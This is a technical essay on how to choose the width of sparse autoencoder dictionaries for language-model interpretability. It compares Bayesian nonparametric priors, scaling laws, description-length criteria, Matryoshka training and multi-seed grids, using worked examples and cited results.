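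L0 corresponds more loosely to the number of levels in hLDA. A document draws words only from the topics on its path, much as an SAE reconstructs an activation only from its active latents. Absorption also resembles a document taking no words from a general topic on its path. But hLDA still places the specific topic below the general one, so a reader can see how they are related, while an ordinary SAE dictionary is a flat list that doesn't link the latent for "short" to the latent for S-words.

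The most important difference is that an SAE has no posterior. Training produces one dictionary, and retraining with other seeds shows how much the directions vary, but the researcher sets the width of every run. Repeated runs of hLDA gave different numbers of topics, so analysts had a reason not to trust any one of them. Three SAE runs with 12,288 latents each provide no such evidence about the number of features. Expressing uncertainty about that number would require something more, such as a prior on the width or a description-length score.

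### Features that recur, and widths that suit a task

Many latents seem to persist when the width changes. In the first doubling that Leask and colleagues tested, 879 of the wider SAE's 1,536 latents had a close match in the narrower one. In ReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues found a latent for plants whose direction was almost the same at the smallest and largest widths (similarity 0.95). On an image model, a latent for golden retrievers had a similarity across widths of 0.99 for ReLU and 0.98 for TopK.

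Most ReLU latents did not split. Choi and colleagues took the latents that agreed well between seeds in the smallest dictionaries and looked for similar ones in the largest. Only 12 to 37 per cent of the ReLU latents, depending on the model, had two or more counterparts. The share was much lower for TopK, but 45 to 55 per cent for ConSDL. ConSDL's latent for plants, for example, matched four narrower ones, which responded to plant species, crops, flowers and the like. How often a general latent splits therefore depends on the training method as well as the width. L0 also rose from 32 to 128 in this comparison, so width may not explain all the splitting.

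A latent can keep the same direction but respond to different text, so comparing directions alone can miss the change. In the S-word example, the general latent's direction is exactly the same after it stops responding to "short", because only the encoder changes. This may not be common, though, since Leask and colleagues found that latents with similar directions in their two smallest dictionaries usually had similar activations too.

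Agreement between runs is at least some evidence that a latent is real. On synthetic data with known features, Choi and colleagues found that methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. They acknowledge that agreement alone doesn't prove recovery. A training method could make the same mistake with every seed. For example, absorption might recur if the penalty favours it each time.

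The best width also depends on the use. Leask and colleagues tested how well a single latent could predict a labelled property, such as the sentiment of a product review, in eight datasets. The relation between width and accuracy was complex and varied by dataset. When they removed latents to erase one concept without disturbing others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, although the decline was uneven. The erasure result is less secure because a later audit described by Shi and colleagues recommends against the measure Leask and colleagues used.

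Karvonen and colleagues studied transformers trained on chess and Othello, where they could check SAE latents against the actual state of the board. SAEs with 8,192 latents captured the board state better than those with 4,096, although the usual quality measures did not distinguish the two widths. This gives a researcher who wants to read the board a good reason to prefer the wider dictionary, regardless of how many features the transformer has.

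## Can a prior or another criterion choose the width of a dictionary?

A researcher who trains SAEs on a chess-playing transformer can compare widths by checking the latents against the board. Nobody has such a record of the right features for language models, so researchers need another way to choose the width. Bayesian topic models suggest putting a prior on the number of features. A researcher can also study how reconstruction improves with width, count the bits that a dictionary saves, or train several widths at once. Each of these methods can produce a number of features, but that number depends on at least one setting that the researcher has to choose.

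### A prior for items with many features

The CRP puts each item in exactly one group, but a token activates dozens of latents. *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich, 2006) describes a prior for items with several features each, the Indian buffet process (IBP). Each item, such as one activation, is a customer who walks along a buffet with infinitely many dishes and may take as many as they like. Each dish is a feature.

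- The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean a. (A Poisson distribution is a distribution over counts whose variance equals its mean.)
- The ith customer takes each dish that m earlier customers have tried with probability m/i, then adds a Poisson number of new dishes with mean a/i.

Each customer takes an average of *a* dishes, regardless of place in line. After *N* customers, the expected number of different dishes taken is *a*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*), or *a*·H_N.

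Suppose an SAE has an L0 of 64 and is trained on a billion tokens. Setting a = 64 to match the L0 gives an expected total of 64 × 21.3, or about 1,360 features, far below a common width such as 16,384. This doesn't show that the SAE is too wide, because this version of the IBP uses a single number to set both the features per item and the total, which Ghahramani and colleagues consider an undesirable constraint.

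Their two-parameter version separates them. It adds a second setting, r, which they interpret as repulsion between features. (They call the two settings α and β.) The ith customer takes an old dish with probability m/(r + i − 1) and adds new ones with mean ar/(r + i − 1). The average per customer is still a, but the expected total becomes

a × [r/r + r/(r + 1) + … + r/(r + N − 1)].

The sum in brackets is the expected number of tables in a CRP with γ = r. For a = 64 and a billion tokens, direct calculation gives these totals:

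| r | Expected number of features | Added by ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 15 |
| 1 | 1,360 | 150 |
| 10 | 11,800 | 1,470 |
| 100 | 103,000 | 14,700 |

An expected total of 16,384 requires an r of about 14.1. At the L0 and number of training tokens that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2, each of their eight widths would correspond to a value of r between about 1 and 170. The expected width thus depends on r much as the number of groups depends on γ.

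With a and r fixed, the prior also allows little variation in the width. The total has a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation at r = 14.1 is only 128, less than 1 per cent of the mean. For 10,000 documents and γ = 1, the CRP's standard deviation was 30 per cent of its mean. An analyst who is unsure of the width would have to put a prior on r as well.

Many of these features would be extremely rare. The expected number active on exactly m tokens is close to ar/m when m is small compared with N. At r = 14.1, about 6,800 of the 16,384 features would be active on fewer than one token in a million, and Choi and colleagues call a latent dead below that rate. As with small topics, the number of features counted depends on the minimum frequency required.

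*Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (2015) allows any distribution over the number of features per item, such as the fixed number in a TopK SAE, whereas the ordinary IBP imposes a Poisson distribution. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) keeps the expected total number of features below a fixed limit, however many items arrive. So the choice of prior again determines whether the number of features grows with the data.

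### Dictionaries learned from noisy photographs

In *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations* (2009), Zhou, Chen and colleagues learned dictionaries using the beta process, a prior that gives each dictionary element its own probability of use. Averaging over those probabilities yields the IBP. They cut a photograph into overlapping blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represented each block as a weighted sum of a few elements plus noise. An SAE represents an activation in a similar way.

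They allowed up to 256 elements and inferred the noise level along with everything else. For one photograph at three levels of added noise, they report the following numbers of important elements, excluding any used by fewer than 0.1 per cent of blocks.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Important elements |
|---|---|
| 15 | 196 |
| 25 | 128 |
| 50 | 34 |

These counts came from the image rather than the prior. A photograph of 256 × 256 pixels has 62,001 such blocks, so the settings of Zhou and colleagues give a = 0.033 and r = 7,750. With these values, the expected number of elements that pass the 0.1 per cent cutoff under the prior is less than one. The inferred dictionaries were also as good at removing noise as a standard method that used all 256 elements and was given the correct noise level.

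But the picture under the noise was the same in all three cases, so the counts measure how many elements the data can support at a given noise level, not how many the picture contains. The upper limit may also have affected the counts. When Zhou and colleagues learned a dictionary from 4,000 blocks taken from 100 images, they inferred 237 elements out of a possible 256. They say that many other settings of the prior gave similar results, but they don't show those runs, and a photograph has no known number of elements to compare with.

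Ghahramani and colleagues tested an IBP model on known features. They made 100 images of 36 pixels each by combining four shapes and adding noise, and their sampler recovered the shapes clearly. But they displayed only the four most common features, so the sampler may also have produced rarer, extra features that they did not show.

Noise would be harder to define in an SAE with this prior, because a language model computes its activations exactly, whereas a photograph contains physical noise. The noise variance, σ², would describe how much reconstruction error the researcher tolerates. If an extra feature lowers the squared error of an activation by Δ, it raises the activation's log-probability by Δ/(2σ²), so halving σ² doubles the evidence for the feature. Raising r from 1 to 14.1 makes a new feature about 14 times as probable in advance. Lowering the squared error by 5.3σ² has the same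 effect, and that is less than 1 per cent of the typical squared error of a 768-dimensional activation. So σ² would probably matter more than r, just as η usually matters more than γ in a topic tree.

If the program learned σ² instead, errors in the model's assumptions could still add features. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) points out that the beta process has no mechanism for declaring two elements redundant, even when their directions are nearly the same. The paper proposes clustering the elements with a Dirichlet process, which brings back a concentration parameter.

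Scale is another obstacle. A Gibbs sampler for these models has to update a variable for whether each item uses each element. The photograph requires about 16 million such updates per pass, while a billion tokens and 16,384 latents would require about a million times as many.

### Why reconstruction never says stop

SAE researchers more often look at how the training loss changes with width. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, cite studies, including one by Gao and colleagues (2024), that found the loss falls predictably as a power law in the number of latents. If the loss were proportional to M^−0.1, for example, every doubling of the width M would lower it by about 7 per cent. Such a curve has no point at which the dictionary is complete. It can be used to find the best width for a fixed amount of compute,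 because a wider SAE needs more compute per token and so trains on fewer tokens, but the best width would change if more compute were available.

Michaud and colleagues model SAE training as allocating M latents among features, where the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+p). In the simplest case, each feature is either present or absent, and one latent represents it perfectly. The best solution then assigns one latent to each of the M most common features. Widening the dictionary adds rarer features one by one, and the loss falls as M^−p.

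Other features vary continuously in several dimensions, like the circle that represents the days of the week. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. When they trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided it into ever shorter arcs. Suppose that the loss from one manifold falls as n^−q when n latents cover it. If q is larger than p, the number of features found still grows in proportion to M. If q is smaller, it grows only as

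M^((1 + q)/(1 + p)).

At p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.4 times as many features, because most of the new latents go to manifolds that already have some. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, so many latents went to a single common manifold that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The loss still followed a power law, so the problem wouldn't be visible from the scaling curve alone.

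Nobody has measured p or q for a language model, so it is not known whether real SAEs behave this way. The paper's experiments gave mixed results. Some artificial manifolds absorbed thousands of latents, but when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss soon levelled off as latents were added.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests how L0 affects TopK SAEs when the features are known. Each artificial activation combined four of 256 features, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 latents. At an L0 of 64, about 32 latents accounted for 90 per cent of the contribution to a 16-dimensional feature. At an L0 of 32, the number rose to 647, while for 4-dimensional features it stayed near 8. This is plausibly because four 16-dimensional features need 64 active latents for an exact reconstruction,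 and with half as many the SAE has to rely on specialised latents that each fit a small region. A researcher who counted each latent as a feature would therefore have overcounted by very different amounts in the two runs, even though the features and the width were the same.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a criterion under which width has a cost. Imagine sending activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each one, the message must identify the active latents and give their strengths. If a strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

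L0 × (B + log₂ M)

bits, since log₂ M bits pick out one latent from M. The minimum description length principle says to choose the SAE with the shortest messages among those that reach a given reconstruction error.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and B = 7, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and one latent active at a time, takes 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest message, but by a smaller margin.

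Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. In the GPT-2 example, this reduces the total number of bits only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62 at the same error. The dictionary itself adds very little on a large dataset. At 7 bits per number, its 25,000 directions take 134 million bits, or less than half a bit per token over 300 million tokens.

The researcher still has to set the permitted error, and this choice can greatly change the selected width. The next table lists the SAE with the shortest message for each minimum R², among Choi and colleagues' nine TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. Message lengths are calculated from the formula with B = 7.

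| Minimum R² | Chosen width | Chosen L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3,072 | 32 | 595 |
| 0.91 | 6,144 | 32 | 627 |
| 0.92 | 12,288 | 32 | 659 |
| 0.93 | 3,072 | 64 | 1,189 |
| 0.94 | 12,288 | 64 | 1,317 |
| 0.95 | 3,072 | 128 | 2,379 |
| 0.96 | 12,288 | 128 | 2,635 |

As the required R² rises from 0.92 to 0.96, each increase of 0.01 switches the choice between the narrowest dictionary and the widest. A finer grid would remove some of these jumps, and the published R² values have only two decimals. But someone must still decide how much error to accept before using the criterion to choose a width.

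Ayonrinde and colleagues tried it on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same error on unseen images. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments, and wide ones with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents represented pen strokes that many digits share. The result is appealing, but nobody knows the true features of handwritten digits, and language models may behave differently.

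They also show that description length can discourage needless splitting. When two features each have a latent, adding a third for their combination always lowers L0. But if the features are unrelated and each is present on 10 per cent of inputs, the third latent raises the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active from 0.938 to 0.954 per input. If the features instead occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, the third latent lowers the number to 0.685, so description length favours adding it.

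Absorption is harder to prevent this way. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 words begin with S and 25 of those are "short". The ordinary code takes 0.638 bits per word if the general latent is active on all 100, and 0.553 if it is off for "short", so it favours absorption, just as the sparsity penalty does. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that the message includes a specific latent only when its parent is active. The code without absorption then takes 0.550 bits per word, slightly less than with it. But if every active latent also needs 7 bits for its strength, the code with absorption is again shorter, by 0.17 bits per word.

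### Training several widths at once

For a Matryoshka SAE, the researcher chooses several widths instead of one, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The training objective adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first 1,000 latents, only the first 4,000, and all 16,000.

The S-word example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the general latent is in the first group, the latent for "short" is in the second, and each feature has a strength of 1. With the whole dictionary, absorption reduces the penalty by 25λ, as before, without increasing the reconstruction error. With the first group alone, the squared error on each "short" is 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it is not, so absorption adds 25 to the narrow dictionary's error. If both reconstruction errors have equal weight, absorption lowers the total loss only when λ is greater than 1, which would be a very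 heavy penalty for features of this strength.

The same objective can also distort the general latent through hedging, because the first group's error falls from 25 to 17.4 if that latent's direction includes some of "short". The placement of the group boundaries matters too. If both latents belong to the first group, that group can reconstruct "short" without the general latent, so the objective does not discourage absorption. The researcher therefore has to choose a list of widths and a weight for each, instead of a single width.

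Less absorption doesn't necessarily improve performance on other tasks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs of the same design, with about 16,000 latents each. Predictions of a labelled property from a single latent were 76.8 per cent accurate for the Matryoshka SAE and 76.7 per cent for the ordinary one. On RAVEL, which tests whether changing one attribute of an entity leaves its other attributes unchanged, the scores were 0.731 and 0.729. Both differences are within the reported uncertainty.

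### Letting training switch latents off

A researcher can also start with more latent units than necessary and let training disable the surplus. In *Natural Representation of Composite Data with Replicated Autoencoders*, Negri, Bergamini and colleagues (2019) did this by training an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty that shuts down some of its units. They call the number of units that remain active the inferred dictionary size. This size depends on the penalty weight, since a heavier penalty leaves fewer units active.

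They chose that weight from the data. As it increased, the error on unseen examples rose slowly and then quickly, and they took the value at the bend in the curve as the best. On artificial data with 160 known features, the number of features recovered was highest at the same value. This result supports the criterion with a kind of test that the photograph dictionaries lacked.

The training method also mattered. Negri and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder with a group of copies pulled together by a gradually increasing force. This pull favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. Both methods recovered all the features when there were 80. With 160, only the group did, and it kept clearly more units active than the single autoencoder at high sparsity. The two methods would therefore give different dictionary sizes for the same data and penalty.

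Their autoencoders also had fewer units in the relevant layer than inputs, whereas an SAE for GPT-2 may have a hundred latents for each dimension of the activation. Success in the easier setting doesn't show that the bend in the error curve would indicate the right width for a language model's SAE.

Bayesian versions of the idea use a prior to identify dimensions the model doesn't need. *ARD-VAE* (2025) gives each dimension of an autoencoder's code its own variance and puts a gamma prior on the inverse of that variance. It treats dimensions with low variance as unnecessary. The method applies to variational autoencoders, which add random noise to a compressed code and don't require most of its entries to be zero.

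*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds such noise to SAEs in an attempt to control how finely the latents divide concepts more directly than width does. The noise makes latents that differ only slightly hard to tell apart, so keeping both is less useful. A weight in the training objective sets the strength of this effect. Showing that the data determine the number of distinct latents would require varying that weight and the starting width, and checking the results against known features.

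### Choosing a width in practice

No criterion settles the width by itself, so a researcher learns more from training SAEs across a grid of settings than from training just one. Many studies still fix the settings by convention. For example, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses a width of eight times the model's dimension and k = 64. It trains three to five SAEs per condition with different seeds, which shows how stable the latents are at those settings but not at others.

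The grid should vary width and L0 separately. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B range from about 16,000 to a million latents, but the target L0 rises with the width, from 20 to about 650. This is a reasonable way to train useful SAEs, and an IBP with a fixed r would also link a higher L0 to more features. But if a latent splits as both increase, nobody can tell whether width or L0 caused the split. Three widths, three values of L0 and three seeds require 27 SAEs, which is feasible for small models and could be done on a sample of layers for large ones.

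The researcher can then report how many of those runs contain a counterpart to each latent of interest. The report should state the similarity threshold for a match and compare activations as well as directions. A latent for plants that recurs in 25 of 27 runs is a much safer basis for a claim about the model than one that appears only at the largest width.

When a dictionary is meant for a particular task, its performance on that task is the best guide to width. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests how well 15 dictionaries steer a network that processes astronomical images. All 15 did better than random directions of the same size, which scored 13.4 per cent. But three dictionaries with the same width (2,048) and L0 (32) scored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 per cent, and reconstruction error did not predict which dictionaries would steer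 well. Someone comparing two widths with one run each could easily mistake a difference of this kind for an effect of width.

Such tests also need a baseline that has learned almost nothing. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which an SAE scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations, even though its directions had barely moved from their random starting values. If a wide dictionary beats a narrow one on a task but doesn't beat an equally wide one with nearly random directions, the gain may come from having more latents to choose from rather than from better features.
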